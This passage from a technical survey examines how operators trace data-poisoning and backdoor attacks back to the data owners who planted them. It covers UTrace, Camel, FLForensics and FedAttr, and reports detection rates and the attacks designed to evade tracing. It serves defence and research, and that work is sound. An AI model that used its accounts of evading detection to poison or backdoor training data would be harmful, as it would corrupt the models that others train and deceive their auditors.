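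Other recent tools look for planted examples without starting from a misclassification event. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares each training image with a small set of images known to be clean. Across twelve attacks, it reports an average true positive rate above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 2% on each dataset, both measured per image. With 500 planted images among 50,000, even a 1% false positive rate would flag 495 honest images, about as many as the planted ones. An auditor who does have a misclassification event can test the list by unlearning the flagged images and checking whether the error disappears.

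*Checkerboard* (2026) shows that PoisonSpot, a 2025 tool that records how individual training examples affect sensitive parameters during training, can fail against a new clean-label attack. The scores of honest CIFAR-10 images varied so much that the 20 planted images did not stand out, and PoisonSpot missed most of them while flagging many honest images. Shan and colleagues' clustering measures the effects of examples differently but also depends on planted and honest examples being separable, so this attack would be a useful test for it.

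Some operators can read all their training data but have no saved gradients. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) considers a code-completion model that has produced insecure code. Its tool, CodeTracer, uses a language model to describe the unsafe behaviour, retrieves the training files that contain the most similar code, and uses a language model to judge whether each file behaves in the same unsafe way. In the paper's standard set-up, most attacks planted 20 files among 80,000 clean ones.

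CodeTracer measures resemblance, so it can't show that a file caused the error. A programmer who innocently wrote the same insecure code could appear on its list. Gao and colleagues argue that clustering methods transfer poorly to this setting because attackers design the planted code to look harmless. They also object that large training systems don't keep gradients. This objection is weaker if the operator still has checkpoints, because the auditor could then recompute the gradients from the training files, though this might take a lot of computation.

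### From training examples to a data owner

With a list of suspicious scans, the operator can look up who supplied each one. If the seventh hospital planted 500 scans, a list made with the precision and recall of the Witches' Brew test on CIFAR-10 would contain 484 of its scans and one or two from other hospitals. The operator would then have little trouble identifying the source.

Counting each party's flagged examples works less well when the attack is small. The Bullseye Polytope attack on CIFAR-10 used only five planted images. If the method finds all five and also flags one clean image, precision for that investigation is 83%. The average precision of 98.4% would be consistent with one such mistake in about ten investigations. If five hospitals had each planted one scan, an innocent sixth hospital with one flagged scan would have the same count as each attacker. A rule that ignored hospitals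 with only one flagged scan would clear the innocent hospital, but it would also clear all five attackers.

The records also have to cover more than who delivered the file. In a false-label attack, the scan may be genuine and the label false, so the operator needs to know who assigned the label and whether anyone changed it later. In a clean-label attack, the important change is to the image, so the records need to cover changes to the image as well. If two hospitals submit the same planted scan and the training firm deletes one copy as a duplicate, the record should keep both names so that the operator doesn't accuse only the hospital whose copy remains.

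In the experiments, the researchers knew which examples they had planted, so their accuracy figures don't account for mistakes in records of who supplied the data. Shan and colleagues consider making such records accurate and resistant to tampering an open problem. As a partial solution, each hospital could sign every scan and label on delivery. The auditor could then check a flagged scan without relying on files that the training firm or an intruder might have altered.

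Random errors in the records would do little harm in the seventh hospital's case. If 2% of the records named the wrong supplier, about ten of its 484 flagged scans would be listed under the other nine hospitals, roughly one each. But someone who could edit unsigned records could put another hospital's name on all 484.

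## Experiments in which the data stay private

When hospitals train a model under MPC, the servers know which hospital each scan came from, because every hospital submits its own secret pieces. But they can't read a scan or learn that a particular one looks suspicious. Shan and colleagues' clustering could in principle run on the pieces, but skipping the scans cleared in earlier rounds would reveal which scans had been cleared. The servers would therefore have to process the whole training set in every round of every investigation.

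Rose and colleagues considered this too expensive and built UTrace on gradient similarity instead. The servers do most of the work once, during training.

In the first two versions of the paper, UTrace uses gradient similarity alone, and unlearning is the competing method. The third version combines the two, according to its abstract. The results below come from the earlier versions, so they show how well gradient similarity works by itself.

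### Shrinking the training record

For CIFAR-10, Rose and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters. At four bytes per number, full gradients for the 50,000 training images at ten checkpoints would take up 22 terabytes. UTrace reduces this in two steps. The servers first keep only the gradient for the last layer, which has about 5,000 parameters in this network. This also saves time, because training software calculates gradients from the last layer backwards, so the servers can stop almost as soon as they have run the model on an image. Rose and colleagues found that using only the last one or two layers generally made tracing slightly less accurate.

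The second step is a *random projection*. The servers multiply each gradient by a matrix G of random numbers, which turns it into a much shorter list. Each entry in the new list is a random weighted sum of all the old entries. If the matrix has r rows and the servers draw its entries from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/r, then for any two gradients u and v

E[(Gu) · (Gv)] = u · v

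where E is the average over all the matrices they might have drawn. Gradients that pointed in similar directions therefore still tend to do so after compression.

This holds only on average, and a single matrix can be inaccurate. If u and v have length 1 and are at right angles, their true dot product is 0, but the dot product of their compressed versions is typically off by about 1/√64, or 0.125, when the matrix has 64 rows. Rose and colleagues draw a new matrix at every checkpoint so that the errors partly cancel when the auditor adds up the checkpoints. If the servers used the same matrix throughout, one unlucky draw could distort the whole investigation.

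Keeping 512 numbers per gradient would shrink the 22 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Rose and colleagues kept only 64 numbers per gradient, but at 50 checkpoints, which comes to 640 megabytes. The checkpoints themselves take up more space than that. Each operator also has to store its own piece of every number, so the total across all operators is several times larger.

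### From single scans to a score for each hospital

The servers score each scan as in GAS, but with the compressed gradients. They again weight the cosine at each checkpoint by the learning rate at that point in training.

The learning rate has a large effect on the score. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training took 30 passes through the data, and the learning rate fell to a tenth of its previous value after passes 10, 20 and 25. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the first ten passes therefore carry about 90% of the weight. If the model learned the planted behaviour after that, most of the evidence would receive very little weight.

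The auditor then has to combine a hospital's 5,000 scores into one. Averaging them hides poisoned scans when there are few of them. Suppose a malicious hospital planted 25 scans that score 0.8 each, while its other 4,975 scans average 0.1. Its overall average is 0.1035. An honest hospital might average 0.1, and ordinary differences between hospitals could easily exceed that gap of 0.0035. Rose and colleagues also considered adding up all of a hospital's gradients first and comparing the total with the event, but the other scans would outweigh the planted ones there too.

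UTrace averages only the k highest scores in each data owner's dataset:

s_i = (1/k) × (sum of the k highest scores in dataset i)

With k = 32, the malicious hospital's score includes all 25 planted scans and its seven best honest ones. If those seven score 0.4 each, the hospital gets 0.71. An honest hospital whose best 32 scans all score 0.4 gets 0.4, so the gap is now easy to see.

The choice of k is a compromise. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, values below 16 made the results worse, which Rose and colleagues attribute to the score leaving out planted images. Large values include too many honest images. With four malicious owners and a BadNets attack, the true positive rate fell from nearly 100% at k = 32 to below 40% at k = 64. For subpopulation attacks, the rate was highest at k = 256. Rose and colleagues chose k = 32 because it gave good results for several attacks.

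The drop at k = 64 is surprising, because the attackers planted 2,500 images, or about 625 per malicious owner, which is more than enough to fill the top 64 places. Perhaps only a few dozen of the planted images scored much higher than the best honest images.

An operator doesn't know which attack to expect, but doesn't have to choose k before training, since the record contains the gradients for every scan. The auditor could try several values during an investigation, but each additional value would increase the chance of accusing an honest hospital, so the threshold would have to be stricter.

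The auditor then ranks the data owners by score and accuses those above the threshold.

### Camel

The main competing method for tracing under MPC is Camel, from *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* by Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues (2022). They presented it at a workshop on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Hidde Lycklama and Anwar Hithnawi, two of the six authors, later worked on UTrace.

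Camel approximately unlearns each data owner's dataset in turn. If ten hospitals supplied the data, the servers prepare ten altered models, each with one hospital's influence reduced. When a clinic reports an error, the servers run the clinic's scan through all ten. If the error disappears or becomes much less likely in the seventh model, the seventh hospital is the main suspect.

To compare accuracy, Rose and colleagues scored each owner by how much the loss on the wrong label rose after unlearning. They compared costs with Camel itself. They ran the accuracy tests on ordinary graphics processors, outside MPC, so the results don't include errors from the approximate arithmetic in MPC protocols.

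### One to four malicious owners

Rose and colleagues varied the number of malicious owners from one to four out of ten. They kept the total number of planted examples the same and divided them at random among the malicious owners. They tested ten attacks on four datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), SST-2 (film reviews) and EMBER (features of Windows programs, some of them malware).

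The table gives the true positive rates on CIFAR-10, using thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

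Unlearning appears to have performed best on BadNets, but it also flagged far more honest owners than the threshold was supposed to allow. With one malicious owner, its false positive rate was 2.5%, or about one false accusation in every four or five investigations, compared with 0.02% for UTrace. Rose and colleagues explain that the model fits the planted images extremely well, so the loss on the event starts very close to zero. Unlearning an honest owner's data can then change that loss by several orders of magnitude, and some of those changes make the owner look guilty.

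For subpopulation attacks, unlearning was more accurate than UTrace with one malicious owner, but almost useless with four. UTrace did better with four, but still caught only 24% of them. That is about one culprit per attack on average, compared with 0.72 when there was a single malicious owner. This is too few for an operator who wants to catch everyone involved, but one correct accusation may be enough to start a wider inquiry.

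The two clean-label attacks were much harder to trace. For Witches' Brew, UTrace ranked a malicious owner first in every test, whether there was one attacker or four. When there were four, none of their scores exceeded the threshold. Even when the list of accused owners is empty, an operator with strong evidence of poisoning could use the ranking to choose which hospital's records to examine first. But some hospital always ranks first, even when the model has made an ordinary mistake, so the ranking alone can't justify an accusation.

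The 50% rate for Witches' Brew is also imprecise. The reported rates are consistent with 24 attacks. If there were 24, UTrace identified the single attacker in 12 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%.

Unlearning did better on Sleeper Agent for every number of attackers. This may be because the trigger has to work on many different images, so the planted images match the combined gradient of many inputs rather than the gradient of the one input the auditor has. Witches' Brew has only one target. Rose and colleagues don't test this explanation. They point to the small number of planted images, the strict limits on how much each image changes, and the variable success of the attacks themselves.

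Rose and colleagues conclude that UTrace did better than unlearning in most cases, with Sleeper Agent as the exception. In their own figures, though, unlearning also ranked the owners better in subpopulation attacks with one, two or three attackers. The two methods seem to have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine them, as the third version of the paper does. But if the auditor accused everyone who exceeded either threshold, honest owners would face two tests instead of one, and both thresholds would have to be stricter to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%.

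### Film reviews and malware

The gap between the methods was wider on film reviews and malware, as the next table shows. Each cell gives the true positive rate with one malicious owner, followed by the rate with four.

| Data and trigger | UTrace | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, a pair of arbitrary letters | 82.8%, 33.6% | 3.1%, 0% |
| Reviews, biblical writing style | 100%, 85.2% | 85.9%, 4.7% |
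| Reviews, a particular sentence structure | 100%, 59.0% | 93.8%, 0% |
| Reviews, a fixed sentence | 100%, 81.3% | 100%, 0% |
| Malware, a pattern in randomly chosen features | 32.8%, 1.6% | 3.1%, 0% |
| Malware, a pattern in features important to the model | 100%, 98.4% | 100%, 5.9% |

Unlearning did poorly on the reviews because its threshold was too high, whereas for BadNets on CIFAR-10 the threshold was too low. It still ranked every malicious owner above every honest one in all four attacks on reviews, and UTrace's ranking was slightly worse when the trigger was a pair of letters. But a suitable threshold is hard to choose when it depends so heavily on the attack, because the operator has to set it before knowing what the attack is.

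UTrace performed very differently on the two malware attacks, although each used 6,000 planted examples, 1% of the training set. Rose and colleagues suggest that a backdoor built on features the model already relies on has a more prominent effect on the gradients. The attack that used such features kept the correct labels on its examples, while the one with randomly chosen features used false labels. So clean-label attacks aren't always hard to trace, though the two on CIFAR-10 were.

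For Fashion-MNIST, the paper's text reports that unlearning ranked the owners perfectly for all attacks, but the detailed results show this only for BadNets. When the attackers just changed the labels of some images, only UTrace ranked the owners perfectly. With four such attackers, UTrace caught 44.7% of them at the threshold, while unlearning caught 0.7%.

Rose and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 with 20 data owners, of whom two to eight were malicious. UTrace became less accurate on BadNets, and its true positive rate fell from 89% with two attackers to 43% with eight. But it improved on subpopulation attacks, catching 96% of attackers when there were two and 60% when there were eight, while unlearning fell from 40% to zero. UTrace may have improved because each honest owner had half as many images as before, and so fewer that could score highly by chance. With two subpopulation attackers,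 however, its false positive rate was 0.4%, four times the target.

In all these experiments, the data owners had nearly the same mixture of classes. Real hospitals differ more. One may specialise in lung cancer and another may mostly see healthy people. The threshold would have to allow for such differences.

### Attacks aimed at unlearning

Rose and colleagues designed three attacks to exploit the weaknesses of unlearning. The first weakens the backdoor by making the planted labels inconsistent. The second links the planted error to the model's ordinary accuracy. Unlearning an honest owner's data lowers that accuracy, which also disturbs the planted error and makes the honest owner look responsible. The third combines the first two.

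When the attack used inconsistent labels on CIFAR-10, unlearning had a true positive rate of 22% with one malicious owner and zero with four. UTrace's rates were 99.5% and 95.3%. Unlearning did better against the second attack, catching 79% of single attackers and 19% of groups of four. UTrace caught all the single attackers but only 78% of the groups of four. Dividing the poison among four owners therefore helped the attackers against both methods.

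The combined attack defeated unlearning almost completely when there was one malicious owner. Unlearning caught the attacker in 0.6% of tests and ranked the owners barely better than chance. Rose and colleagues measure ranking with the *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages a score for each test of 1 if the attacker comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Unlearning averaged 0.315, and putting ten owners in random order would average 0.293. UTrace ranked the attacker first every time and caught the attacker in 99.8% of tests.

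*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which is not about tracing, reports that several practical methods of approximate unlearning failed to remove the effects of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a relatively large amount of computation. Tracing can still work when unlearning is somewhat incomplete, because the auditor only needs to detect that unlearning one owner's data weakened the planted behaviour more than unlearning the other owners' data did. But it would be risky to clear a hospital just because the model still makes the mistake after the servers have unlearned that hospital's scans.

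These comparisons favour UTrace, since Rose and colleagues designed the attacks to defeat unlearning and didn't design any to defeat gradient similarity.

### What a trace costs under MPC

Some calculations that take almost no time on an ordinary computer are slow under MPC, because the servers have to exchange messages at each step. Division and square roots are especially expensive, and a cosine needs both, since the servers have to divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients. The direct method calculates two square roots. UTrace multiplies the squared lengths first and then calculates

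(u · v) × 1/√(‖u‖² ‖v‖²)

which needs only one. MPC researchers already had fast methods for 1/√x because many training algorithms use it.

The servers also avoid calculating most of the cosines. They first use the plain dot product, as TracInCP does, to select the 512 most promising images from each owner, and then calculate cosines only for those. With ten owners and 50 checkpoints, this reduces the number of cosines from 2.5 million to 256,000. To make the selection, the servers sort all of an owner's images in secret, together with the numbers needed for the cosines, and keep the top 512 rows. Looking up the selected images directly would reveal which ones they were.

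This shortcut failed on film reviews because the dot product didn't select the relevant planted examples, so Rose and colleagues calculated every cosine for that dataset. The cause may be the weakness that Hammoudeh and Lowd found in TracInCP, which could keep well-learned planted examples off the shortlist.

The table compares the costs on CIFAR-10, with and without protection against dishonest servers.

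| Task | UTrace | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, servers follow the protocol, local network | 374 hours | 696 hours |
| Preparation, dishonest servers, local network | 1,372 hours | 2,734 hours |
| One trace, dishonest servers, local network | 187 to 217 seconds | 27 seconds |
| One trace, dishonest servers, long-distance connection | 370 to 374 minutes | 73 minutes |

If the servers follow the protocol, UTrace takes 44 to 48 seconds per trace on a local network and about 105 minutes over a long-distance connection.

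UTrace is slower than Camel during an investigation because it runs the event through 50 checkpoints, while Camel runs it through only its ten altered models. With dishonest servers and a local network, the 50 runs took 137 seconds, and calculating the cosines in the most direct way would have added at least 249 more. A trace still takes less than 100 times as long as a single prediction.

Preparation takes most of the time. With protection against dishonest servers, it takes 57 days for UTrace and 114 for Camel. Both methods process each of the 50,000 images 50 times. UTrace processes each image once per checkpoint, while Camel makes five passes through the data for each of the ten owners. UTrace is faster mainly because it calculates gradients only for the last layer. Its advantage would increase with more data owners, since Camel has to prepare a separate model for each one. With 20 owners,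 Camel's preparation would take about twice as long, but UTrace's would take the same time if the training set didn't grow.

On a local network, Camel's faster traces would make up for its extra preparation time only after about 26,000 investigations. Rose and colleagues describe Camel's preparation as comparable to a full training run, so UTrace would increase training time by roughly half.

### Weak evidence and ways round it

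For clean-label attacks, Rose and colleagues suggest that auditors might need more misclassification events or some information about the type of attack. Several events would help most with a backdoor, because the attacker can use the trigger repeatedly. If UTrace caught a lone Sleeper Agent attacker in 35% of single-event investigations, and the events were independent, three events would give a 73% chance of catching the attacker at least once. The events probably aren't independent, since they all involve the same model and planted images. Witches' Brew targets a single input, so there may never be a second event.

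UTrace also relies on planted examples pushing the model in the same direction as the event. The planted examples in the experiments did so at least to some extent, but Rose and colleagues think an attacker might be able to avoid this. A neural network's earlier layers turn an image into features, and the last layer uses those features to choose a label. Planted examples might change the features in a way that causes the error only indirectly, so their gradients might have little in common with the event's.

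Rose and colleagues didn't build such an attack, but saving only the last layer could make one harder to detect. The auditor could check the earlier layers by recalculating the gradients from the saved checkpoints, but this would require the original scans, which the hospitals may no longer have.

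## Experiments in federated learning, where only model updates are sent

In federated learning, the scans stay at the hospitals, so an auditor can't sort them or calculate a gradient for each one. But the server receives a model update from each hospital in every round. Each update combines the effects of thousands of scans and comes from a known hospital, so an auditor can score the hospitals directly, without first finding the scans responsible. This also works for model poisoning, in which a hospital tampers with the update itself and may leave no poisoned scans to find.

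A server normally has no reason to keep an update after combining it with the others. But Gao and colleagues point out that federated tracing methods typically assume somebody stored gradient information during training.

### A score from the stored updates

Jia, Fang and colleagues describe FLForensics, their method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), as the first of its kind for federated learning. They presented it at NeurIPS in 2025. *TraceFL* (2023), which has a related aim, finds the neurons that most affected a given prediction and measures how much each data owner contributed to them.

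In FLForensics, the server saves the shared model and every data owner's update, by default in every tenth round. After a misclassification, the auditor calculates the gradient of the loss for the event at each saved model and compares it with the updates. The score of data owner i is

s_i = −Σ_t α_t ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · g_i,t

where x is the clinic's scan, y is the wrong label "benign", w_t is the shared model in saved round t, g_i,t is the owner's update and α_t is the server's learning rate. This is gradient similarity with an update in place of a training example's gradient. The minus sign makes the score positive when the update made the wrong label more likely. In the experiments, Jia and colleagues also rescaled each update to length 1, so that owners with unusually large updates didn't dominate the scores.

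This score can't always distinguish a malicious hospital from an honest one that sees mostly healthy patients. Nearly all of the honest hospital's scans are labeled "benign", so its updates make the model more likely to answer "benign" to any input, including the clinic's scan. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, s′_i, with the same label but a different input x′, which can be random noise. The honest hospital should score highly on both inputs, while a malicious one should score highly only on the clinic's scan.

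A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, then groups owners with similar pairs of scores. The auditor sets aside every group whose average score on the event is zero or less. For each remaining group, the auditor divides the average score on the noise by the average score on the event, and accuses the group if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups together. For each owner that fits no group, the auditor calculates a separate ratio and compares it with the same threshold.

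Suppose the network has grown to 100 hospitals, with these made-up scores:

| Hospitals | Average score on the clinic's scan | Average score on noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 malicious | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 honest, with mostly healthy patients | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 70 other honest | −1 | −1 | – |

The first two groups together have a ratio of 38/110, or 0.35, so the auditor accuses the 20 malicious hospitals and clears the other 10.

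The threshold is an average of the remaining groups' ratios, weighted by their total scores on the event, so at least one group always falls at or below it. If any group has a positive average score, the method will label at least one group malicious, even when the event was an ordinary mistake. If only two groups remain and both are malicious, the method wrongly clears the one with the higher ratio.

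Jia and colleagues suggest a test for ordinary mistakes. The auditor stops if every remaining group has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, because the event and the noise then look too similar. The test recognised 48 of 50 attacks and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes. The default settings don't allow groups of fewer than seven owners, so a single missed mistake can lead to several false accusations at once.

### What the theorem assumes

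Jia and colleagues prove that malicious and honest owners' scores differ in the expected way, starting from a formal definition of poisoning. In every saved round, any malicious owner i and honest owner j must satisfy

ℓ(x, y; w_t + g_i,t) ≤ ℓ(x, y; w_t + g_j,t)

ℓ(x′, y; w_t + g_i,t) ≥ ℓ(x′, y; w_t + g_j,t)

Compared with the honest owner's update, the malicious owner's must favour the wrong label at least as strongly on the event and no more strongly on the comparison input.

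The proof also assumes that the loss changes in a straight line over a step the size of one update. The loss after an update is then the loss before it plus the dot product of the gradient and the update. The loss before the update is the same for both owners, so it cancels. Multiplying by the learning rate and adding up the rounds gives s_i ≥ s_j and s′_i ≤ s′_j, and therefore

s′_i − s_i ≤ s′_j − s_j

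This result, Theorem 3, requires that every owner takes part in every saved round and that the comparison input is a real example with the label y. A separate theorem shows that honest owners with many examples of that label score at least as high on the event as other honest owners, but it assumes that the first group's updates favour the label more.

The definition already contains most of the theorem's conclusion, since it implies that a malicious owner scores at least as high on the event as any honest one. In the experiments, however, this score alone often failed to separate malicious owners from honest owners who had many examples of the target label. The theorem also allows the scores to be equal, so it doesn't guarantee a gap for the clustering algorithm to find.

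The step from differences to ratios has a further problem. Jia and colleagues state that if both owners have positive scores on the event, the malicious owner's ratio is lower than or equal to the honest owner's. But the malicious owner could score 2 on the event and −1 on the comparison input, while the honest owner scores 1 and −1. Both inequalities then hold, but the ratios are −0.5 and −1, so the honest owner's is lower. The claim holds if the malicious owner's score on the comparison input isn't negative.

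Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail in practice. Their experiments also depart from the theorem by using random noise as the comparison input and rescaling the updates.

### Results on five datasets

Jia and colleagues used 100 data owners, 20 of them malicious, on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Sentiment140 (tweets). On ImageNet-Fruits, a set of fruit photographs, they used 40 owners, eight of them malicious. They distributed the images unevenly, so that half of the images with each label went to one-tenth of the owners.

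In the *Scaling* attack, malicious owners add a trigger to copies of their own examples, change the labels, and can multiply the resulting update to increase its effect. *ALIE* ("a little is enough") uses the same examples, but the owners craft their updates by solving an optimisation problem. The *Edge* attack adds mislabelled examples that are unlike the rest of the training data, such as unripe bananas labelled "cucumber", and uses no trigger. Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

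| Dataset | Scaling | ALIE | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| MNIST | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Sentiment140 | 100%, 2.5% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 3.8% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 87.5%, 3.1% |

The method made six false accusations, all in three of the 15 combinations. It therefore accused about 0.6% of the honest owners, six times the rate Rose and colleagues aim for. Jia and colleagues picked one misclassified input at random for each dataset, so these results give little evidence of how much the error rates vary from event to event.

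The second input makes a large difference. Without it, the false positive rate was between 10% and 16% in 13 of the 15 combinations. On CIFAR-10 with the Scaling attack, the version without it wrongly flagged ten of the 80 honest owners, the same number as had received the extra images with the target label.

Jia and colleagues also adapted Shan and colleagues' clustering and Hammoudeh and Lowd's GAS, giving both methods access to the owners' training data. On CIFAR-10, both identified every malicious owner but also misidentified between 10% and 23% of the honest ones as malicious. This may be partly because Jia and colleagues accused every owner with an above-average share of flagged examples, so a few mistakes could be enough to incriminate an honest owner.

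FLForensics also worked against larger groups of attackers. When 40% of the owners were malicious, it missed 5% of them and flagged no honest owners. In a test with a clean-label attack, it identified every attacker but also flagged five honest owners.

### Keeping the updates

The stored CIFAR-10 updates from 150 rounds and 100 owners took up 15 gigabytes. Saving 50 rounds gave equally good results, but with only ten, the method wrongly flagged three honest owners. The model was small, so each update took up only about a megabyte. For the 11-million-parameter network in Rose and colleagues' experiments, 150 rounds with 100 owners would need about 670 gigabytes, while 50 rounds with ten hospitals would need 24 gigabytes.

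Storing the updates also creates a privacy risk. An attacker who breaks into the server after training can take updates that the server would otherwise have deleted, and may be able to reconstruct some of the training data from them. Storage adds no risk if the attacker controls the server from the start, because that attacker can copy the updates as they arrive.

An accused hospital may also dispute that a stored update is its own. Signing every update would prove where it came from but not how the hospital produced it. The survey *SoK* describes federated learning as a record to which the parties can only add entries, and reviews ways to verify each entry. Proofs that the server combined the updates correctly are fairly mature, but proofs that a data owner trained correctly still require a lot of computation and rarely work for modern models.

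### Attackers who try to avoid detection

Jia and colleagues tested several ways for an attacker to make FLForensics less accurate, using the Scaling attack on CIFAR-10. Most of these also made the attack less effective. When the malicious owners attacked with 50% probability in each round, the trigger worked 55% of the time and FLForensics missed 10% of the malicious owners. At 20% probability, it missed 35% of them, but the trigger worked only 20% of the time.

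When the trigger was too small to have much effect, the method missed all 20 malicious owners and flagged ten honest ones. This confirms that it can flag innocent owners when poisoning didn't cause the error.

The tests don't include attackers who know which rounds the server will save and behave honestly during those rounds. The server could protect itself by choosing the rounds at random and keeping the choice secret.

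Attackers may also be able to manipulate scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) reports that one data owner could greatly increase its own measured contribution, and reduce that of most honest owners, while test accuracy stayed nearly the same.

### Compared with defences during training

Other methods try to stop bad updates as they arrive. Trim discards each parameter's extreme values before averaging, and Median uses the middle value instead. FLTrust relies on a small clean dataset held by the server, and FLAME filters out suspicious updates. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against each defence and against plain averaging.

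| Dataset and attack | Plain average | Trim | Median | FLTrust | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Scaling | 68.2% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ALIE | 95.6% | 75.4% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Edge | 17.4% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| MNIST, Scaling | 95.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| MNIST, ALIE | 94.4% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| MNIST, Edge | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 58.0% | 7.0% |

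All four defences stopped two of the three attacks on MNIST, so an operator has good reason to use one. On CIFAR-10, none of them stopped Scaling or ALIE, and Trim and Median made Scaling more successful. FLForensics still caught every Scaling attacker on CIFAR-10 when the server used any of these defences, although with FLAME it also accused three honest owners.

FLDetector tries to identify malicious owners during training by looking for updates that are inconsistent from round to round. On MNIST, it correctly classified 96% of owners under the Scaling attack. Under the ALIE attack, it separated the two groups perfectly but swapped their labels, marking all 80 honest owners as malicious and all 20 malicious owners as honest.

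### When the server can't see individual updates

Because updates can expose training data, many federated systems use *secure aggregation*, which lets the server learn the total of the updates but not any single one. For example, one hospital can add a secret random number to its update while another subtracts the same number, so the two cancel in the total. FLForensics needs each owner's separate update, so it can't run on these totals.

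*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a compromise based on group testing, a technique for finding a few infected people by testing mixed samples. The server learns the total update from each of several overlapping groups of owners and tests each total for signs of poisoning. Suppose one group contains hospitals 1, 2 and 4, and another contains 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group fails, the second group's result clears hospital 2, leaving 1 and 4 as suspects. If both groups fail, the cause could be hospital 2 alone or one malicious hospital in each group.

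Smaller groups make it easier to find the attacker but give less privacy. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the method gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among r owners, where r is the smallest number of owners whose updates the server can isolate by adding and subtracting group totals. In the example, r is 3. The method needs some groups to pass, because if all of them fail, it flags every owner as an attacker.

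FedGT removes malicious owners during training, before anyone has seen a misclassification. In principle, an operator could also store the sum of each group's updates and use it to trace a later misclassification. Without rescaling, the FLForensics score for a sum of updates equals the sum of the members' scores, so the auditor could score each group without seeing any individual update.

*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) estimates each owner's update from group totals. The server requests several totals for random groups that include a given owner, and several for random groups that don't. It then estimates that owner's update by subtracting the average of the second set from the average of the first, because the other owners' updates cancel out on average.

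Zhang and colleagues used the method to find owners who had broken a licence by training a language model on watermarked documents, which contain a hidden statistical pattern. The shared model soon learns the pattern from the guilty owners, so testing each owner's updated model directly wrongly flagged more than half of the honest owners, even with access to the exact updates. The researchers instead measured how much each owner's estimated update strengthened the pattern and combined the results over several rounds.

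In 12 training runs with ten owners, three of whom had used the documents, FedAttr identified all three every time and never flagged an honest owner. It added 6.3% to the training time. Because the runs tested honest owners only 84 times in total, the true false positive rate could still be about 3%. When the owners' data differed greatly, the method identified only 67% of the owners who had used the documents, and when the data differed even more, it wrongly flagged 11% of the honest owners.

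Zhang and colleagues also tried FLForensics on this task. With only ten owners, its default clustering algorithm failed and flagged nobody. With a different algorithm, it identified between 33% and 100% of the guilty owners but falsely flagged 19% to 24% of the honest ones. The test was harsh because the guilty owners weren't attacking the model. Still, the results suggest that a consortium of ten hospitals couldn't use FLForensics with its default settings.

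FedAttr also weakens the privacy that secure aggregation provides, since a better estimate of an update reveals more about it. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on this leakage that falls as the groups grow. With the settings in their main experiment, the first term of the limit alone allows about 0.85 bits per round for each independent direction in which the updates vary. The actual leakage may be much lower, but the limit isn't a strong guarantee. They also assume that every owner follows the protocol, which a poisoner may not do.

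Tracing is even harder if the server doesn't know who the owners are. *WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu, 2026) addresses how to hold anonymous malicious owners accountable under secure aggregation.

The hospitals could also split their updates into secret pieces, as in Rose and colleagues' system, and store the pieces on separate servers. Every server has the shared model, so it can calculate the event's gradient once the clinic discloses its scan. Each server could then multiply its pieces by that gradient, and the servers would only have to add their results to get a hospital's score. Rescaling the updates to length 1 would require slower joint calculations. Each investigation would also reveal a little more about the updates, so the hospitals would need to limit how many the operator could run.

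## Experiments with language models

Suppose the ten hospitals also train a chatbot, and it tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a medicine. A classifier's mistake is a single wrong label, but the chatbot's answer may run to several hundred words, most of them harmless. The chatbot could also have worded the same bad advice in many other ways. The auditor first has to decide which part of the answer to investigate.

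A language model writes one token at a time, so its loss on an answer is a sum over the tokens:

ℓ(answer) = −Σ log p(token | the text before it)

The gradient of this sum reflects the answer's grammar, tone and subject as well as the dangerous dose, so an accurate leaflet about the same medicine may score highly. To reduce this problem, the auditor can write a second answer that differs only in the dose, score every training document against both answers, and subtract one score from the other. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) used this kind of contrast to trace what a model had learned about grammar. For two of its four grammatical patterns, scores without the contrast weren't enough to find the relevant sentences.

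The training data is also much larger. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. If 250 planted documents were enough to affect a model of this size, as they were in Souly and colleagues' smaller models, the auditor would be looking for about one planted document in every 13 million.

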